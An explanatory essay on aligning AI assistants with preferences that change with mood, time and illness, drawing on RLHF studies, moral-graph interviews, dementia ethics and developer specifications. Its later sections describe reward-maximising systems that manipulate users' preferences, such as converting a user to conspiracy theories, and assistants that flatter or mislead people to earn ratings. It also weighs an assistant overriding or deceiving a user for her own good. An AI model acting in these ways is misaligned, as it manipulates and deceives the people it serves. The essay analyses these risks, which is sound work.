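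In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether training and question wording can bring people's answers closer to what a learning algorithm assumes. Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost 1 point for each move, and gained 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal.

The researchers considered two main ways to judge a path. One adds up the points earned along it. The other, called regret, measures how much the driver's decisions reduced the best total still available. Suppose one driver collects two coins in three moves directly away from the goal, while another makes three moves towards it. The first path has -1 point so far and the second has -3, so someone judging by points so far would choose the first. But the first path needs six more moves than the second to reach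 the goal and will finish 4 points behind even with its two coins, so someone judging by regret would choose the second.

In the first experiment, the interface displayed one of these two figures for each path. Participants' choices shifted towards whichever figure they saw, even though nobody told them to use it. Developers can't display these figures in practice, because calculating them requires already knowing the person's reward function. In the second experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the figures themselves, with ten people in each group. This also shifted their choices strongly in the intended direction.

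The third experiment changed only the question, with nine people in each group. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards points so far. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards regret, but the change could have been due to chance. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each path was likely to lead. This significantly moved answers towards regret, which wasn't the measure they intended. Developers therefore need to test a new wording rather than rely on their own sense of what it means.

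Teaching people to answer reflectively may also tire them. When participants learned to calculate regret in one game and then had to apply it in another, their choices became no more consistent with regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since these participants reported more trouble focusing than those who had learned a simpler calculation. Answers that fit the assumed model also don't guarantee a better reward function. People taught to add up points in the original game did so more consistently, but the reward function learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly.

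The worry about this approach is that a question can shape the answer it is meant to measure. The researchers say they aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. They can tell the two apart in their game because they taught everyone what each object was worth, but nobody has taught Ruth what an explanation of p-values is worth. If the app asks "Which answer would help you understand statistics?", it suggests that she ought to care about understanding, and she may choose the long answer because it sounds more admirable. The paper cites experiments in which people who believed their answers would train a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted.

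"Which do you prefer?" isn't a neutral question, because it leaves each person to decide which occasion to answer for. Two explicit questions give the developer more information than one vague one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make a similar point about lotteries. A winning ticket is better than a losing one if people judge the immediate outcome, but buying either was a mistake if they judge the quality of the decision. A system that learned only one of these judgments would misunderstand what people think about lotteries. To check whether the wording is creating the answers, a developer could see whether people answer consistently across several phrasings with the same meaning, then compare their answers with what they choose on a free morning.

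### Asking about values directly

Comparisons between answers don't show why someone preferred one. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) uses a chatbot to interview people about what matters to them. It defines values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may look for one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Being open is only a practical requirement, but the intimacy matters to them for its own sake.

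The interviewer asks about meaningful choices the person has made and what she paid attention to when making them. It then writes a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of the things she attends to. This makes vague words more precise. For example, two people may both say they value honesty, but one may attend to the strength of the evidence for a claim and the other to whether a listener might misunderstand.

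People then compare cards for a particular situation. Klingefjord and colleagues count one value as wiser than another for someone if, once she has learned to choose by the first, she no longer needs the second. The first might capture what was important about the second, or balance it against something else. Combining many such judgements produces a moral graph, in which each link runs from one value to a wiser one for a given situation. Unlike in a vote, a value that few people started with can end up prominent in the graph.

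Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, including how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. About 89 per cent felt well represented by the process, and the same share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although no one had designated these people as experts. The researchers left training a model on the graph to future work.

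The method assumes that people can recognize and describe their values in an interview. Its focus on past choices is a strength because, as the researchers argue, someone who only repeats a slogan will struggle to describe what she attends to when living by it. For Ruth, such an interview might reveal that she wants to be able to explain an idea in her own words, which no number of clicks on short answers would show.

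But people also come to the interview in a particular state of mind, and one interview can't show whether a value is constant. If Omar sat down with the chatbot on a quiet Sunday, his card might be about caring for his ageing parents, and he might sincerely call that value wiser than ambition. On Monday he might produce a different card. The approval figures measure what people thought of the process, not whether they would give the same account on another day. Participants also said they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them, but the conversation may have revealed values they already had or helped form new ones. A second interview some weeks later, in a different mood and with a different interviewer, would help distinguish these possibilities.

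Values cards also leave out most urges by design. Ruth's wish to get to bed probably wouldn't count as a value under the definition, but it was a good reason to give her a short answer. A developer who used only her card would give her the page of coin tosses at midnight.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model of decisions that includes both. They call preference a "thin" concept because it conveys only that one option is better than another. "Thick" concepts such as health or humour also describe what is good about the better option. In their model, a person evaluates each option by several thick concepts, weighs the evaluations against each other where she can, and then decides.

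Suppose Ruth gives the long answer 9 for understanding and 2 for ease, and the short one 4 and 8. When she is tired, understanding might have a weight of 0.3 and ease 0.7, so the long answer gets 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.1 and the short one 6.8. When she is rested, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the long answer gets 7.6 and the short one 4.8. Only the weights have changed, and her ratings of each quality are the same. A developer could test whether this is what happens by asking her to rate each quality separately in both states. If she also gave the long answer a lower mark for understanding when she was tired, her state would be affecting the ratings themselves.

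Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone may not reveal the concepts behind them, and suggest drawing on what language models have learned about such concepts from text. They offer their model as a direction for research and report no experiment with it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes using thick models of value to align institutions as well as AI systems.

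Another option is to aim for informed preferences, meaning what someone would want if she knew more and had thought longer. This helps when a person is mistaken, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it gives no guidance when her values change and the new ones are no better informed than the old. They favour aligning an assistant with standards for its role that the people affected would negotiate. A good tutor, for instance, gives a tired student a short answer and offers to return to the subject later. An assistant could follow that standard without first measuring how much Ruth values statistics. It would still have to notice that she was tired, and a standard written for students in general might suit her badly.

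### The methods compared

A developer could combine several of these methods by recording the person's state, asking separately about now and later, and repeating both questions in another state. The developer could then interview the person about the reasons behind the answers that stay the same. No experiment described here has tested this combination.

| Method | Data needed | Key assumption | Strongest evidence | Main weakness |
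|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the state | Repeated choices with the state noted each time | The chosen mix of states fairly represents the person | Fine-tuning reward models to use context greatly improves their judgements within it | Constancy doesn't show endorsement, and the mix is a value judgement |
| Hindsight simulation | Decisions, simulated outcomes and ratings given afterwards | The urge misleads people about consequences | Among 200 people, the regret rate was 23 per cent with hindsight training and 64 per cent without | It corrects expectations but leaves the person in the same state |
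| Asking again later | Paired ratings from different days | The urge has passed and the person judges the earlier occasion fairly | Eight people revised many ratings, and trust usually fell | The later answer comes from a state too, and many second ratings are missing |
| Changing the question | Answers to separate, tested questions about now and later | People understand the wording as intended and can predict their wants | Wording and training shifted choices in small studies of a grid game | The question may create the answer |
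| Values cards and the moral graph | Interviews about past choices and judgements of which values are wiser | People can recognize and describe what they value | About 89 per cent of 500 Americans felt well represented | One interview can't show constancy, and the cards leave out legitimate urges |

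## When a lasting value should outweigh a present want

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use this example to ask which of a person's preferences an AI system should serve when they change over time. Suppose Alice still cares about her health and is simply hungry. The argument for refusing her has three premises:

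1. Alice's concern for her health is a stable value, and her wish for fast food is a momentary want.
2. A stable value is more truly a person's own than a momentary want.
3. When two of a person's wants conflict, a helper should serve the one that is more truly hers.

If all three are true, the assistant should refuse to order the food.

### Testing the premises

We assumed the first premise about Alice, but an assistant would have to infer it. She might have recovered, or she might want one burger at a friend's birthday as part of a generally healthy life. Suppose refusing does her 1 unit of good if her request is a mere craving and 3 units of harm if she has a good reason for it. Refusing is then better than complying only if the chance that the request is a mere craving is above 75 per cent.

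The second premise is plausible for wants that a person rejects when she is calm, like the unwilling smoker's craving. But people endorse satisfying most of their passing wants. A thirsty hiker doesn't reject her thirst, and on Saturday Ruth may well agree that a short answer was right for her at midnight. In these cases there is no conflict between value and want for the assistant to settle.

The third premise fails because a want can deserve a lot of weight even if the person disowns it. Suppose a climber breaks a leg and begs for morphine. He has always wanted to be tough enough to do without it, and next week he may be ashamed that he asked. His rescuer still has a strong reason to give him the drug, because the pain is terrible while it lasts.

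A wish to stop can also prevail for reasons unrelated to how long it lasts. Suppose a woman who has wanted a large tattoo for years tells the artist to stop halfway through the outline. She will probably regret stopping, but he has to stop because she is entitled to withdraw her consent to what he is doing to her body. She can also come back next week to finish the tattoo, but she couldn't easily have it removed if he carried on.

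Even given these cases, a lasting value has a stronger claim than a present want if the person has judged in several moods that she should not act on this kind of want, if she would lose little by going without, and if giving in would make her lose something hard to recover. Alice's burger may meet the first two conditions but hardly meets the third, since one burger does little harm. A recovering alcoholic's first drink could meet all three.

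### Values a person has lost

Alice still cares about her health while she orders the burger. But dementia can take a value away for good, and philosophers disagree about whether the lost value should still count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a woman who identifies deeply with her intellect and regards life with dementia as degrading. While she is well, she records her wish that nobody prolong her life if she develops it. Once she has dementia, she no longer cares about her intellect or holds that wish, and she enjoys gardening and listening to music. Suppose she then catches treatable pneumonia.

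The philosopher Ronald Dworkin would give priority to her earlier wish. He distinguishes experiential interests, which are interests in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, which are interests in what one values coming about. A woman who wanted to play with dolls as a child gains nothing from a doll at sixty if she would no longer enjoy it. But if a sailor cared about preserving his boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he has died. Dworkin thinks the patient's interest in avoiding the indignity of dementia is like the sailor's interest in his boat, and remains one of her most important interests even when she can no longer understand it.

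The comparison with the boat is weaker than it looks, because preserving the boat takes nothing from the dead sailor, while following the woman's earlier wish would deprive her of the life she is enjoying.

Dworkin (1986) also argues from autonomy in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*. He considers two explanations of why we let people make choices that seem bad for them. One is that people usually know their own interests best. But we also let people smoke when they think smoking is against their interests, so this can't be the whole explanation. The other, which he prefers, is that autonomy allows people to shape their lives according to their own values. Someone with serious dementia has lost the general capacity to do this, so her present wishes can't cancel a decision she made while she still had it.

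Dworkin admits that his view has "austere consequences", since it applies even to a patient who pleads to live. Carers may have humane reasons to treat such a patient, but he thinks doing so would violate the patient's autonomy. He gives a past decision this authority only if the person actually made it with her present circumstances in mind. It isn't enough that refusing treatment would fit her character. By this standard, a value that an assistant has merely inferred from someone's old conversations has no such authority.

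The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser favors the patient's present interests. She argues that a decision about care can affect only the present and the future, so there is no use in catering to interests the patient no longer has. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she holds that carers should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and participate in life. She and Dworkin disagree largely about whether something can be good for a person who has become unable to care about it.

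Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts many of Dworkin's ideas but argues that some people with dementia can still form critical interests. She separates the ability to value something from the ability to act on that value in a complicated world. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still care about her family or believe in helping others, but be too confused to work out how to act on these values. Jaworska thinks the woman's carers should supply the practical reasoning she has lost and let her present values guide them. Jaworska looks back to earlier values only when a patient can no longer value anything.

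Jaworska's argument gives authority to what the patient values now, not to whatever the patient wants at the moment. She has also argued that survival can outweigh an earlier wish even when the patient no longer values anything. She reasons that a period of dementia at the end can do only limited damage to the story of a successful life, whereas the patient's whole future depends on the treatment.

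Life-and-death cases force a choice between what a person used to value and what they want now, but everyday cases often allow a compromise. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) describes Ms. Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia and delights in giving family heirlooms to neighbours and friends. Keeping them in the family used to mean a lot to her. Franklin-Hall asks whether she can still understand what she used to value and why. If she can, she has changed her mind, and the old value no longer counts. If she can't, the old value still matters to some extent for her good, as does the pleasure she now takes in giving. Her daughter might then keep a few of the most treasured pieces and let her give away the rest.

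By this test, being tired or hungry almost never makes someone lose a value. Ruth can explain at midnight why she wanted to learn statistics, so if she decides then to give up the course, an assistant can't treat her decision like a symptom of dementia. She will also be rested by Saturday and can reverse the decision then if she regrets it.

### Binding oneself in advance

Alice told the assistant to refuse her later requests, which goes further than expressing a value. Philosophers call this kind of arrangement a Ulysses contract, after the hero of Homer's *Odyssey*. He wanted to hear the Sirens without going to them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and keep him there even if he begged for release.

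In psychiatry, people can make this kind of commitment through a self-binding directive. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that it gives advance consent to involuntary admission or treatment in a future crisis, and that the person can't revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it. Dutch law explicitly provides for such directives. Ruhr-Universität Bochum gives the example of people with bipolar disorder, who may spend a lot of money during a manic episode and regret it afterwards. They can specify in advance which behaviour should lead to their admission if a partner or friend notices it. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, argue that this can seem the most rational choice for someone who knows that mania will almost certainly do her enormous damage.

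Dworkin's discussion of a Jehovah's Witness helps show what could make an earlier commitment binding. The man's religion forbids blood transfusions, and he has signed a document refusing them even if he later asks for one out of weakness. After an accident, he needs blood to survive and pleads for it. Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, even if they are confident that he will be appalled tomorrow. But if the accident had temporarily deranged him and he demanded the transfusion in that condition, Dworkin thinks giving him blood would violate his autonomy.

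In both versions the man wants a blood transfusion now and will later be appalled that he got it, so predicted regret can't explain the difference. Dworkin argues that only the competent man's plea counts as a new decision about his life. On this view, a commitment binds someone only if she made it while competent, foresaw the situation, has not changed her mind while competent, and is no longer competent to revoke it.

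Many supporters of Ulysses contracts want them to bind in more cases than this. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that the contracts are usually meant to apply even when the patient is most likely legally competent. Acting early can prevent the damage, but it also means overruling someone whose judgement may still be sound. According to *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, the main concern about early intervention is how to confirm that the person's capacity to decide about treatment is impaired.

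Hunger doesn't make Alice incompetent, so by Dworkin's standard her assistant should order the food. Her instruction also lacks the safeguards of a self-binding directive, which a patient and a member of the treatment team draw up together and both sign. Alice gave hers on her own, in whatever state she was in. It would be easier to justify a weaker commitment, such as asking the assistant to wait twenty minutes and check again before placing such an order. This would give a craving time to pass without taking the decision away from her.

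Some advance agreements instead protect a person's right to change her mind. *Guideline documents on caesarean section on maternal request in Sweden* describes "birth contracts", in which a woman who has asked for a caesarean agrees to start a vaginal birth but can still choose a caesarean during the delivery. According to one guideline, this promise decides whether some women dare to attempt a vaginal birth. The contracts allow for the fact that severe pain in labour can change what a woman wants, as the study of anaesthesia found. However, one guideline tells staff to follow the contract only as far as medical safety allows.

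### Whether there is a true preference to find

Siding with a person's stable values assumes that she has such values and that they favour one option. Behavioural economists often make a similar assumption when they try to infer what someone would have chosen without errors of attention, information, reasoning or self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. But nobody has given a psychological account of how this inner agent would form its preferences.

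In an experiment with coffee mugs, researchers gave some students a mug and asked how much they would sell it for, and asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. The median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show which figure is wrong. Similarly, hunger affected office workers' snack orders, but that doesn't show whether someone should have ordered the apple or the chocolate bar.

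Even a perfect reasoner may not know which option is better, though economists might expect him to. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, he can follow his inclination to take the more prominent one, as Joe does, without making any error in reasoning, so his choice would still depend on the display.

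This objection also applies to video-platform models that divide a user into an impulsive system and a reflective one. Even if people think in these two ways, it doesn't follow that reflective thinking produces a complete and consistent set of preferences.

The best reply is that correcting a preference doesn't require an inner agent. A smoker may say that he wants to quit, believe that each cigarette makes quitting harder, and regret the last one he smoked. He really has all these attitudes, and they conflict with his choice to light another. Dropping that choice would remove the conflict with the least change to everything else he thinks. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden themselves accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for exactly the same energy supply. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), their response to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, they also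 narrow the dispute a little by acknowledging that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were criticizing.

The reply works for the smoker because his other attitudes all favour the same choice, but it doesn't help with Joe, who could match any reason for fruit with a reason for cake. Two changes could make Joe's choices consistent, and neither is smaller.

The working definition of a stable value avoids the objection for a similar reason. It depends on judgements a person actually makes in different moods, or would make if asked, rather than on what a perfect reasoner would conclude. The drawback is that the definition often doesn't identify any stable value. Ruth probably has no stable view about whether an explanation should take three sentences or five. If so, her present want doesn't conflict with a stable value, and the assistant should give her what she asks for.

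### The charge of paternalism

An assistant that overrides a person's request for her own good is being paternalistic, even when it acts on a relevant value she does hold. Describing her request as a mistake can hide this. Infante and colleagues give the comparison of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right, but the child hasn't made a mistake, because the chocolate really would be pleasant. Similarly, Alice may not be mistaken in wanting the burger.

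One defence of putting lasting values first is that some influence is unavoidable. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein point out that a cafeteria has to display its food in some order, and the order affects what people choose. They argue that since the director can't avoid influencing customers, she should choose the arrangement that is best for them. An assistant likewise has to choose a length for its answers when nobody has specified one, and a developer who always serves the present want has also decided which wants count.

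This defence justifies choosing sensible defaults, but not overriding requests. A cafeteria director can't discuss lunch with every customer before setting out the food, whereas an assistant is already talking to the person. Hausman and Welch distinguish rational persuasion, which leaves people in control of their decisions, from exploiting flaws in their decision-making to steer them. If an assistant says to Alice, "You asked me to refuse this. Do you still want it?", it gives her a reason to reconsider and leaves the decision to her. If it pretends the restaurant has closed, it deceives her, even if she eats better as a result.

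There are precedents for discounting some of a person's present wants. *Constructive Alignment* notes that public health bodies treat preferences formed by addiction or misinformation as legitimate targets for intervention. But a government's anti-smoking campaign is public, and voters can oppose it. A user may not know which of her wants an assistant has discounted, and a developer's mistake could affect millions of people in the same way. Both are reasons for an assistant to tell people when it is giving weight to an earlier wish, and to let them overrule it.

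### When the system changes what people want

So far the assistant has only had to respond to changes in what people want, but it can also cause them. Carroll and colleagues model this with what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. In an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, one function scores every action. In their model, the score also depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state. The designer then has to decide which state's scores to use. Three of the options are:

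- Initial reward scores every step by the preferences the person had at the start.
- Real-time reward scores each step by the preferences she has at that step.
- Final reward scores every step by the preferences she has at the end.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Each showing is worth -100 by his original preferences and 100 by his new ones. If the system does nothing, he keeps his original preferences, and we can score that as 0. The table gives the total score for showing him conspiracy theories at every step.

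| Number of steps | Initial reward | Real-time reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -100 | -100 | +100 |
| 2 | -200 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 | -300 | +100 | +300 |

A system that maximizes initial reward leaves Bob alone. One that maximizes final reward converts him even if it has only one step, because the converted Bob approves of what it did. With real-time reward, converting him lowers the total reward by 100 in the first step and raises it by 100 in each later step, so there is a net gain from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for lasting changes of this kind. If a person's average score after the change would be higher than the best average without it, a system that maximizes real-time reward over a long enough period will always have an incentive to cause the change.

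Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait scores well immediately but lowers people's trust later, so a system that considers only the next step will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

Initial reward looks safe in the table only because Bob started out disliking conspiracy theories. If he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would try to keep him one, even if he later stopped believing the theories. Retraining it on his latest preferences might not help, since by then he could sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories. Initial reward can also lead a system to change people. In Carroll and colleagues' adaptation of Parfit's would-be poet example, Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, but he would hate life as a poet. The system scores well by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, however miserable he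 becomes.

They argue that existing methods resemble the real-time reward and final reward objectives. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximize engagement come close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF can resemble final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, so the assistant can earn a better rating by flattering or misleading them. Even hindsight feedback wouldn't stop an assistant from earning better ratings by changing what people value, since the changed person would still be the judge.

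Real-time reward has an advantage for wants that come and go. If a system learned Ruth's preferences at midnight and applied them all week, it would give her short answers on Saturday morning, when she wants long ones. If it applied her Saturday morning preferences all week, it would give her long answers at midnight. Real-time reward gives her the right length both times, but the same objective also converts Bob. The important difference is that Ruth gets tired whether or not she uses the assistant, while Bob changes because of what the system shows him.

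One objective that Carroll and colleagues propose uses this difference: it maximizes real-time reward but forbids the system to change how the person's preferences would have developed without it. Under this objective, the assistant could adapt to Ruth's tiredness, provided its answers didn't affect how her preferences developed. But a tutor could not get her interested in a new subject, and in most of their examples the only thing the system is allowed to do is nothing.

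Another of their proposals allows a system to influence a person if she would be at least as well off as without it, according to every set of preferences she could come to have. A good tutor might pass this test. In Bob's case, the system can pass only by doing nothing, because his two sets of preferences disagree completely. They compare eight objectives in all and find that each either risks encouraging unwanted influence or can be too cautious to be useful.

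We also can't tell from the numbers whether an influence is legitimate. Suppose the system gives piano lessons to a child who hates practising at first and comes to love it. The scores could be identical to Bob's, but many parents would want the lessons to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story with the same mathematics as their example can make the influence seem desirable.

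### What developers say they want

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes a person's immediate desires from her deeper goals. It asks Claude to respect her right to make decisions about her own life and to give weight to her long-term flourishing. It accepts reliance on Claude if she would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a programming lesson, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve her own skills. That would favour offering Ruth more explanation on Saturday, since she enrolled to understand statistics, but it doesn't settle how much weight her goal should have at midnight.

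The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, limit how far the assistant should go to please the user. They tell the assistant not to flatter people, and the October revision discourages behaviour that could add to their isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. But if someone plans something legal that is risky only to herself, the assistant may express concern and should generally respect her choice. Alice's burger would seem to fall under this rule.

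Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which *THE Journal* described in September 2026, ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, and requires models to accept shutdown. This protects a person's power to act on a present wish to stop the system, even if she has wanted the result for months.

These documents describe what the companies want their models to do and are not evidence that the models do it. At the time of publication, Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training. Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution, but a model can learn a principle and still apply it inconsistently.

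Researchers could have people tell an assistant about a long-term aim and later, when they are tired or hungry, make a request that conflicts with it. They could record how often the assistant complied, reminded the person of the aim or refused, and compare this with the behavior specified in the developer's document. They would also need to ask each person which response she had wanted, once while she was still tired or hungry and again after that had passed.
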